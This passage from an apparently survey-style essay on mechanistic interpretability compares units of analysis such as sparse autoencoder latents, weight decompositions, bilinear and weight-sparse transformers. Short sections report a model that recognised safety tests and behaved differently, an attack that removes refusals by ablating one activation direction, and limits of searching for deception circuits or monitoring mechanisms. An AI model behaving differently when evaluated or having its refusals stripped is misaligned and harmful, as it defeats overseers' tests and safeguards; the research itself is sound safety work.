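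| H9.6 | final "to" | "Mary" | "preposition or verb linked to a person" and "name" | predict a woman's name |

H3.0 and H5.5 mark John as repeated, H8.6 uses this to steer the model away from John, and H9.6 then attends to Mary. To link a component c₁ in one head with a component c₂ in a later one, Cao and colleagues calculate

contribution = g₁(v₁·x)(u₁·v₂)g₂

This is large when both components are active and the first writes in the direction that the second reads. For example, the repeated-name component of H3.0 is among that head's strongest contributors to the components H8.6 uses to read names.

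The evidence is strongest within heads. When Cao and colleagues deleted the query and key components of H8.6 from the model's real weights, the head attended much less to the second "John". Similar deletions in the other heads weakened their attention patterns. But Cao and colleagues report how these edits changed attention, not how they changed the model's answer. The evidence for links between heads depends on the contribution formula, which leaves out the normalisation step between layers.

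They also tested some of the labels on artificial text. For H3.0, they gave the model 60 random tokens followed by the same tokens in a new order. The repeated-name component scored highest among the components that met the threshold for drawing mainly on this head, because it responded much more to the reordered tokens than to the original sequence.

Cao and colleagues used the earlier map to choose which heads and positions to examine, so this experiment shows that ASPD can add detail to a known circuit, not that it could have found the circuit unaided. Some of the agreement also follows from ASPD's design. The query, key and value components with the same number in a layer share a gate, so they are always active on the same tokens. It is interesting that H8.6 uses component 101 for both its keys and its values, but the fact that both respond to repeated names is one finding rather than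 two.

The explanation is also less specific than the behaviour. Cao and colleagues found no component for Mary in H9.6, only ones for women and women's names, which could separate Mary from John but not from Anne. They also found several components for words that follow a name, only a few of which seemed to matter. They suggest that the reason might be feature splitting, which the ablation requirement is meant to prevent.

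### Bilinear layers

Some researchers avoid the gap between a network and its description by changing the network. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built MLP layers out of the same kind of unit that ASPD looks for:

output = Σ gᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ

A small gating network picks eight units at a time from a large pool. The formula is exact here because it defines the layer, so we know the units exist, though we still have to work out what each one does. Transformers with these layers predicted text competitively with ordinary ones for the same compute. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the layers used similar sets of units for related words, such as the names of characters.

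Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a layer with no gates at all. It multiplies the input by two matrices, A and B, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix, P, produces the output:

output = P(Ax ⊙ Bx)

Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. If we choose an output direction u, we can collect the weights of these products into a symmetric matrix Q, so that the amount written along u is xᵀQx. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which gives

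u·output = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

This is exact for every possible input, and we can calculate it from the weights without running the network. Suppose that x₁ is 1 when the text contains "not", x₂ is 1 when it contains a negative word, and the output is their product. The matrix Q has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

If only one of the inputs is on, the two terms cancel. If both are on, the second term is zero and the output is 1. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer language model, in which "not" combined with negative sentiment makes positive words more likely. The circuit had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Those two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activation when the feature was active.

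In networks that classify images, the eigenvectors can be displayed as pictures. For the digit 5, the two most important ones detect the horizontal stroke at the top. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on a puzzle in which the correct label depended on how closely an image matched a hidden target or its negative. One eigenvector contained the target, so they could read the rule from the weights.

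The formula is exact only once we have chosen u. In a shallow image classifier, the directions for the ten digits are an obvious choice. For deeper language models, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs, so their analysis of the weights still depended on activation features. The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, so the five directions of a pentagon in two dimensions could not all be eigenvectors of one Q. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector may combine several meanings.

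*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes whole transformers built from bilinear parts, including attention, and reports that they perform about as well as standard ones on language. But existing models can't be converted exactly. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that most deployed models use gated layers with a nonlinearity, for which no such formula exists, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch.

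### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained models in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

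Gao and colleagues' circuits include both kinds of unit. The nodes are single entries in the activations, such as neurons, and the edges are single nonzero weights. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the model accurate, fixing each removed node at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

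One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. An early MLP produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

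Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict an error that would be hard to foresee from the model's behaviour alone. To count how deeply lists are nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

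These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best models. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. Using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one brings back the problem of a replacement model.

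Even within a sparse model, a small circuit may not be the one the model uses. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results on short English sentences, then pruned a model for the nonsense task of predicting "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing a pronoun took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had different functions before and after pruning. The post attributes these problems to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. In a comment, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition attributes them to the removal of nodes whose effects cancel, and recommends random or adversarial ablation. Networks with readable weights therefore still need the constraint that ASPD dropped.

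Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight could be a unit. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when the removal mattered, and tested the rule on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These units are the network's own weights, not parts found by a learned decomposition, so a decomposition's training objective can't have created them. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no reliable short description.

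## The view that no set of units is the right one

Researchers have variously defended neurons, attention heads, latents, weight components and single weights as the units of a network. Barez and colleagues leave open whether a network should have only one correct description. They point out that someone could explain a circuit by what its attention heads attend to or by the low-rank pieces of its weights, and that the choice depends partly on that person's priorities. A more radical view is that no set of units is the right one, however good the methods become.

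### The argument from disagreement

The simplest case for doubt starts from the disagreement itself:

1. The accounts describe the same network.
2. They name different units.
3. No agreed test ranks the accounts.
4. Therefore, the field has no settled account of the network's units.

The first two premises are easy to accept. Anyone with a copy of a model can check its weights and outputs, so nobody disputes what the network is. The layer with the identity matrix shows how much the lists of units can differ. The premise about tests is disputed.

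The argument shows at most that researchers disagree about the units. Two people who disagree about how many rooms a house has may not have finished counting, in which case there is a right answer that they don't yet know. Or they may not have agreed whether a hallway is a room, in which case there is no right answer until they define "room". To conclude that no set of units is right, we would also have to show that the researchers' disagreement is of the second kind.

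### Replies to the argument

Features and weight components may be answers to different questions. Features show what information a network has at some point, and weight components show which weights act on it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count two explanations as conflicting only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Anyone who relies on this definition to reconcile the two accounts therefore has to show that their goals differ, and the researchers' own descriptions make that difficult. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation, while Bushnaq and colleagues consider good parameter components strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. Both groups also draw graphs of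 how a model gets from a prompt to its next word.

One account may also translate into the other. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system with different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can convert one into the other by a standard procedure, so they don't have to choose. A similar conversion exists for the pentagon network, since each of its weight components writes one feature direction.

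The rule fails in the identity layer, but someone could still recover the five directions from the previous layer. A translation might therefore work for a whole network even though it fails for a single layer. Defenders of this reply need to give a general procedure and show that it works on a network whose units nobody knew beforehand.

It may also be too early to expect agreement. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers disagreed and then made progress in explaining small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects (for example, doing one rotation after another). In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that the networks might have learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave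 a broader one that included them.

If the dispute about units is like this one, new evidence should rule out some candidates or combine them. So far the list of candidates has mostly grown. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents still depend on dictionary size, and APD and SPD, which come from largely the same group, describe one toy network differently. Attempts to learn features and components together are the best sign of convergence, but they had to drop requirements that weight decomposition researchers consider essential.

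### What should be short?

Researchers have many tests for comparing methods, but Barez and colleagues explain that they optimise those methods for different things. SAE researchers compare reconstruction error, sparsity and the quality of features, while circuit researchers compare coverage, faithfulness or the computation required. A better score on one measure doesn't show that a method is better than one designed for a different measure.

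Existing tests can still rule out some units. Nobody defends treating the whole network as a single component, or as a lookup table with a separate component for every training input, as a useful decomposition. Some divisions are therefore better than others, and the view assumes only that there is no agreed test for ranking the serious candidates.

All sides want short descriptions, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they want short descriptions of different things, which makes it hard to rank the sets of units by description length. Researchers use SAEs to find a short description of the activations, which consists of the active latents and their strengths, and VPD to find a short description of the weights that matter on an input. They ultimately want to understand the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output, and a short list of weights is only a stand-in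 for a short account of those steps.

The identity layer shows how much this matters. Suppose that only one input is on and that each number takes 8 bits to record. Describing the layer's activation by its two coordinates takes 16 bits, while naming one of five features and giving its strength takes only log₂5 + 8 ≈ 10.3 bits. For the weights, under the description-length formula from APD, treating the layer as two separate rank-one components takes 2 × (log₂2 + 8) = 18 bits, while treating it as one component of rank two takes only 16. The layer returns whatever it receives, so a good description of the network's computational steps could leave it out.

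| What the description covers | Shortest of these descriptions | Units in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | one of five features and its strength | five |
| The weights used | one component of rank two | one |
| The computation | "the output equals the input" | none |

All three answers come from wanting a short description. The disagreement about this layer is like the one about the hallway, because no further experiment on the layer would change any of these numbers.

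One could reply that the computation is what matters, so it should take precedence over descriptions of activations and weights. Bushnaq and colleagues share this reasonable ambition, but nobody knows how to measure the length of a computation. They concede that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so VPD uses rank and the frequency loss as substitutes.

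One known weakness of rank is that it favours mechanisms in a single layer. The formula assigns 8 bits to the rank of a mechanism that needs one rank-one matrix, but 16 bits if another network spreads essentially the same computation over two layers, with a rank-one matrix in each. Braun and colleagues suggest a version of the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity, as a possible replacement, but they call the idea speculative. They also mention a proposal by Gross and colleagues to measure understanding by how much it shortens a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour. This comes closer to measuring the computation, but the result depends on which behaviour the proof is about.

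Even with a perfect measure of a description's length, researchers would still have to choose how accurate the description should be. Subcomponents affect the output to different degrees, and leaving out those with the smallest effects gives a shorter but less accurate description. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that future versions of VPD predict a cut-off for each subcomponent, so that users could move between a rough summary and a complete account. The subcomponents would stay the same, but the number counted as used on an input would depend on the level of accuracy chosen.

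### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards when everyone agrees on the units. If so, they call that explanation identifiable. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if ideal data would allow only one set of parameter values.

Researchers trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could check every possible circuit. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to find out which gates the network used and where.

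Their first search started from the circuits. They took every subset of neurons and connections that linked the inputs to the output, ran each as a separate network, and kept the 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on and 2 when both are on, it is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. The readings also have to fit together, so that the gates in one layer determine the gates in the next. This requirement eliminates some readings, but each circuit still had an average of about 536 valid ones.

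In their other search, they started with two candidate algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two searches gave more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

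Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The first search's counts are underestimates because it left out the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one valid reading of its circuits. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts still left more than one.

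But training a network on several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. This makes sense because a network with more to do has fewer spare parts, and each part has to satisfy more conditions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation far less than the enormous range of text a language model has to handle. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but that task still has only two possible answers.

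The standard for circuits was also weaker than it could have been. Running a circuit on its own ablates everything else at once, so a circuit can pass the test even if it leaves out components that matter individually but cancel each other out. Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail VPD's stricter requirement. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter standards that would require researchers to show why the parts they left out don't matter. Their experiment is strong evidence that the common tests are too weak to identify an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that no test could identify one.

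### What experiments can settle

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and at what cost. Their answer depends on what they call the information distance. This measures how well a single trial, on average, distinguishes the real network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. If the distance is D and we accept a probability α of wrongly confirming a claim, we need on average at least

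ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

Suppose we claim that a pair of attention heads carries the answer to a question in more than 90% of cases, and the true figure is 95%. The closest network that would make the claim false has a figure of 90%, so

D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

With α at 5%, we need at least about 180 trials. If the true figure is 91%, we need about 5,200.

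Information distance also shows when behaviour is useless as evidence. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so experiments limited to inputs and outputs at that delay can't tell them apart. Recording one internal neuron distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

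They then looked for the smallest set of parts that carries the information a task needs. In a language model, they ran two prompts with different correct answers, copied the outputs of some attention heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched more than 90% of the time. On the task of choosing between Mary and John, GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. Among 30 small recurrent networks with perfect accuracy on another task, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

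These results differ from those of Méloux et al., who found many explanations of a single network. He et al. found that different networks can do the same job in different ways, which is compatible with each network having one correct explanation. Given the researchers' choice of unit type, test and threshold, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient in each of the five models with different seeds. When they raised the threshold to 95%, some of these models needed three heads, so the number of heads needed depends on those choices as well as on the model.

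The method also worked on larger models. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters before testing the claims, along with the expected cost of each test. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. Most current practice is less careful. When a circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, estimating the rate from 100 prompts and accepting the result led to false claims 38% of the time.

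Experiments can settle many claims about mechanisms, so interpretability is not only a matter of taste. But they can't settle the dispute about units in the same way. Information distance distinguishes one network from another, while features and weight components are competing descriptions of the same network. To test which is more basic, researchers would first have to agree on a measurable definition of "basic", and they have not. He and colleagues expect their tests to work equally well on attention heads, SAE latents and other directions, so a latent and a head that does part of the same job could both pass.

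### Choosing units for the task

If no test picks out the basic units, researchers could use whichever units help with the problem at hand. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued more broadly for this approach in late 2025, when it announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which resemble those problems but can be studied today. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

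*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could tell when it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. This made safety tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then observed how the model behaved without it. Simple steering of this kind worked better than more complex methods. Barez and colleagues point out that the work did not fully explain how the model recognises a test. A full explanation wasn't needed, because the purpose was to make the tests more informative.

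The team's argument is mainly about which research is worth doing, but one consequence is that researchers can choose units to suit their purpose without claiming that the network is really made of them. A direction is a good unit for steering if moving along it changes the behaviour we care about and little else. Someone who wants to edit a model's weights may do better with weight components, and someone who wants to know what information a layer contains may prefer features.

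This view has already settled one dispute, which Méloux and colleagues recount. It concerned a method that searches activations for a subspace representing a variable in an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing the activations in such a subspace can switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations can still be used to predict and control what the network does. Both points can be true, because the method is useful for controlling a network even if it is unreliable for finding out how the network works when left alone.

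Usefulness is harder to judge when the important tasks lie in the future. A unit can work well on a proxy task and fail on the real one. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the one used to find them. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to plan around their uses. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory.

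Leo Gao, the lead author of the paper on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the pragmatists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He still wants to understand networks fully, because he thinks this can make it much easier to find out what is going on inside them. As evidence of progress, he points to circuits that are becoming simpler and passing stricter tests. This fairly answers the claim that ambitious research has stalled, but it doesn't show that full understanding would produce a unique set of units. Gao's own circuits also come from models that he and his colleagues trained to have simple circuits.

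The pragmatic position also leaves room for basic units. Comparing units task by task avoids the question of which units are basic, but the results could still help answer it. If the units chosen for steering also turned out to be the best ones for editing, monitoring and predicting errors, the obvious explanation would be that the network is built from those units. If every task favoured different units, that would be the best evidence yet that no set is the right one.

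### What safety researchers think is at stake

How much this matters for safety depends on the kind of claim researchers want to make. Some claims need only one good example. He and colleagues tested whether removing a single direction from a model's activations would stop it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. It did in five models, with 120 to 200 trials each, where refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Anyone worried about attacks on these models has reason to act on this result, whether or not the direction is a basic unit.

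Showing that something is absent is much harder. To show that no pair of heads was enough for a task, He and colleagues had to rule out between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs in each model, which took 100,000 to 300,000 trials. This was possible because a model has a fixed list of heads. A claim that no part of a model is used for deception also requires a list of parts, and different accounts give different lists. A search through heads one or two at a time could miss a mechanism spread thinly over twenty of them.

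Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who find no deception circuit in a transcoder or another replacement model, even though the original model might still contain one. Weight components that add up to the original network avoid this problem, but a search through them could still miss a deceptive mechanism if the decomposition split it into many harmless-looking pieces.

The choice of units also affects monitoring. Braun and colleagues hope that parameter decomposition will help with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces in an unusual way, even if the outputs look normal. If two decompositions disagree about which mechanisms were active, a monitor based on one may flag an output that a monitor based on the other would miss.

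Researchers disagree about how fully a model must be understood to make it safe. Supporters of the ambitious approach think that only a full understanding can rule out hidden dangers, and Barez and colleagues recommend their approach to anyone who wants a long-term guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. Nanda, however, argued in a July 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would be a real help, as long as other safety methods filled the gaps. The units only have to be good enough for that purpose, although researchers still have to decide what counts as a concept before measuring the 90%.

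Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what they searched. For example, if a search finds no deception circuit among the nodes and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, the report should say so rather than conclude that the model has no such circuit. Anyone who prefers other units would then know what remains to be checked.

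## Whether the units change with dictionary size and random seed

If a network consists of certain units, a good method should find the same ones whatever settings the researcher chooses. Varying the dictionary size and random seed is a convenient way to test this because neither is a property of the network. The dictionary size is the number of latents or components the method can use, and the seed fixes the random values its training starts from.

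### Feature splitting

Latents change with dictionary size. One of Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three in its place: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Feature splitting is when several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows.

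Splitting would be harmless if it stopped at a dictionary size that gave the right list of features. According to Zhang and Wang, a dictionary with too few latents must miss or merge some concepts, and one with too many must duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. But Braun and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right size in advance, or how much splitting to permit.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is a right dictionary size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units is made of simpler ones).

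### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They compared pairs of SAEs by adding a latent from the larger one to the smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice.

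Trying every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel, or 43%. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

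The remaining latents overlap with ones in the smaller SAE, so they have to replace those latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues gradually turned each SAE into the next larger one, up to 12,288 latents, by adding the novel latents and then swapping in the overlapping ones. The error fell on average in both steps. Each smaller dictionary therefore lacked information that the next one contained.

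The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the threshold that best separated novel latents from overlapping ones was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The threshold for counting a latent as new therefore depends on the model and its SAEs.

### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if those had merged. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe every coloured shape by using two latents at a time, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a combined one. The larger SAE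 therefore gets a lower penalty even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the meta-SAE latents used to rebuild a direction, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the units of a small dictionary reappear as parts of the units in a large one.

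The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth. But the remaining 45% might include something specific to Einstein. A combination could also function as a unit in the network. If a neuron fires only when all the ingredients are present, "Einstein" has an effect that none of them has alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what the sparsity penalty rewards than about how GPT-2 computes. Zhang and Wang raise a more basic objection, that researchers demand properties such as atomicity and uniqueness without first specifying what the latents are for.

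Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. When they used single latents to detect known concepts, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets.

### The same data with a different seed

Leask and colleagues found much better agreement between SAEs of the same size, where 94% of latents had a close match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, and counted a latent as shared if the direction it reads and the direction it writes each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction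 in its partner.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents across random seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run.

The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other run's SAE could have missed the country-name latent.

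Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier comparisons found so much agreement because the SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, whereas most of Paulo and Belrose's used a top-k rule. In their own tests, smaller dictionaries and ReLU also gave more overlap. A later, larger study shows the drawbacks of the extra stability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, then did similar tests with other kinds of SAE. The table compares SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 60 of them active at a time.

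| SAE | Variation reproduced | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in top-k SAEs at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. They also found that the unstable latents of different runs, taken together, occupy similar subspaces. An SAE might therefore find the right region of activation space in each run but divide it differently.

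They built an artificial example to show how this could happen. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features shared a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) predicts something similar for concepts that lie along curved surfaces. It argues that an SAE can cover such a surface with many different, equally valid sets of directions.

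GPT-2 fits this explanation only loosely. The unstable directions were effectively spread over about 60% of its 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Sharing a region of more than 450 dimensions is much weaker agreement between two runs than sharing a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Attempts at repair

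*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses the effect of dictionary size by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it, which keeps the latents in the smallest dictionaries broad. In a toy model, an ordinary SAE's latent for a general feature switched off whenever a more specific one was active, while the nested SAE's latent stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B, nesting substantially reduced both splitting and merging, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not fully resolve them.

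Another fix aims to make the dictionary depend less on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE reproduced the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But they made the dictionary stable partly by leaving out latents that varied between runs, and they had to train several SAEs first.

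Certain mathematical conditions guarantee a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. *Position* (2025) explains that these conditions concern both the directions and how the features occur together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether this theory applies to standard SAEs, partly because their dictionaries can contain directions that are nearly parallel or opposite.

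### A layer that a transcoder can split without end

Researchers who decompose weights think splitting results from describing activations. In their view, the network's weights limit how finely anyone can divide it, but the number of latents has no limit. Goodfire says larger SAEs show a model's behaviour at different resolutions rather than get closer to the most economical explanation of how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with Braun and colleagues' example of a layer that is just a linear map.

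Suppose an identity layer receives inputs of length 1 that point in every direction, and a transcoder for that layer has evenly spaced latents that each read and write one direction. If only the best-matching latent is active, the transcoder outputs the part of the input along that latent's direction.

| Latents | Active at a time | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 | 5.0% |
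| 16 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 1 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of latents divides the transcoder's error by about four each time, and the number of active latents stays the same. The transcoder's score therefore keeps improving as latents are added, even though the layer does only one thing.

A weight decomposition can't improve its score this way. Written as rank-one matrices, the 32 latents add up to 16 times the identity matrix, when they should add up to the identity itself. Adding a component of −15 times the identity would correct the sum, but random ablations would reveal the problem, as they would for the five pentagon components. Braun and colleagues add that a network can't have more mechanisms than parameters.

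### VPD at four capacities

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether dictionary size affects the number of live subcomponents, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, in the language model they decomposed with VPD. Their main run had 38,912 subcomponents available, and they repeated it with half, twice and four times as many. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

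This is good evidence that VPD does not split its units just because it has spare capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model. The number of live subcomponents depends on how "live" is defined. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a threshold on average causal importance, which gives 9,972 for their main run.

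They also tested for splitting directly by comparing the directions that units write. For transcoders that replace one layer each, 57% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because the test counts a subcomponent with no match as unsplit, and VPD subcomponents have low similarity between runs anyway.

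### VPD with different seeds

Similarity is also low when only the seed changes. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, matched each unit to the most similar unit in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. VPD trains on the model's final output, unlike ordinary transcoders, so they also tested transcoders trained that way.

| Units compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
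| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the output | 0.35 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, directions read or written | 0.13 |

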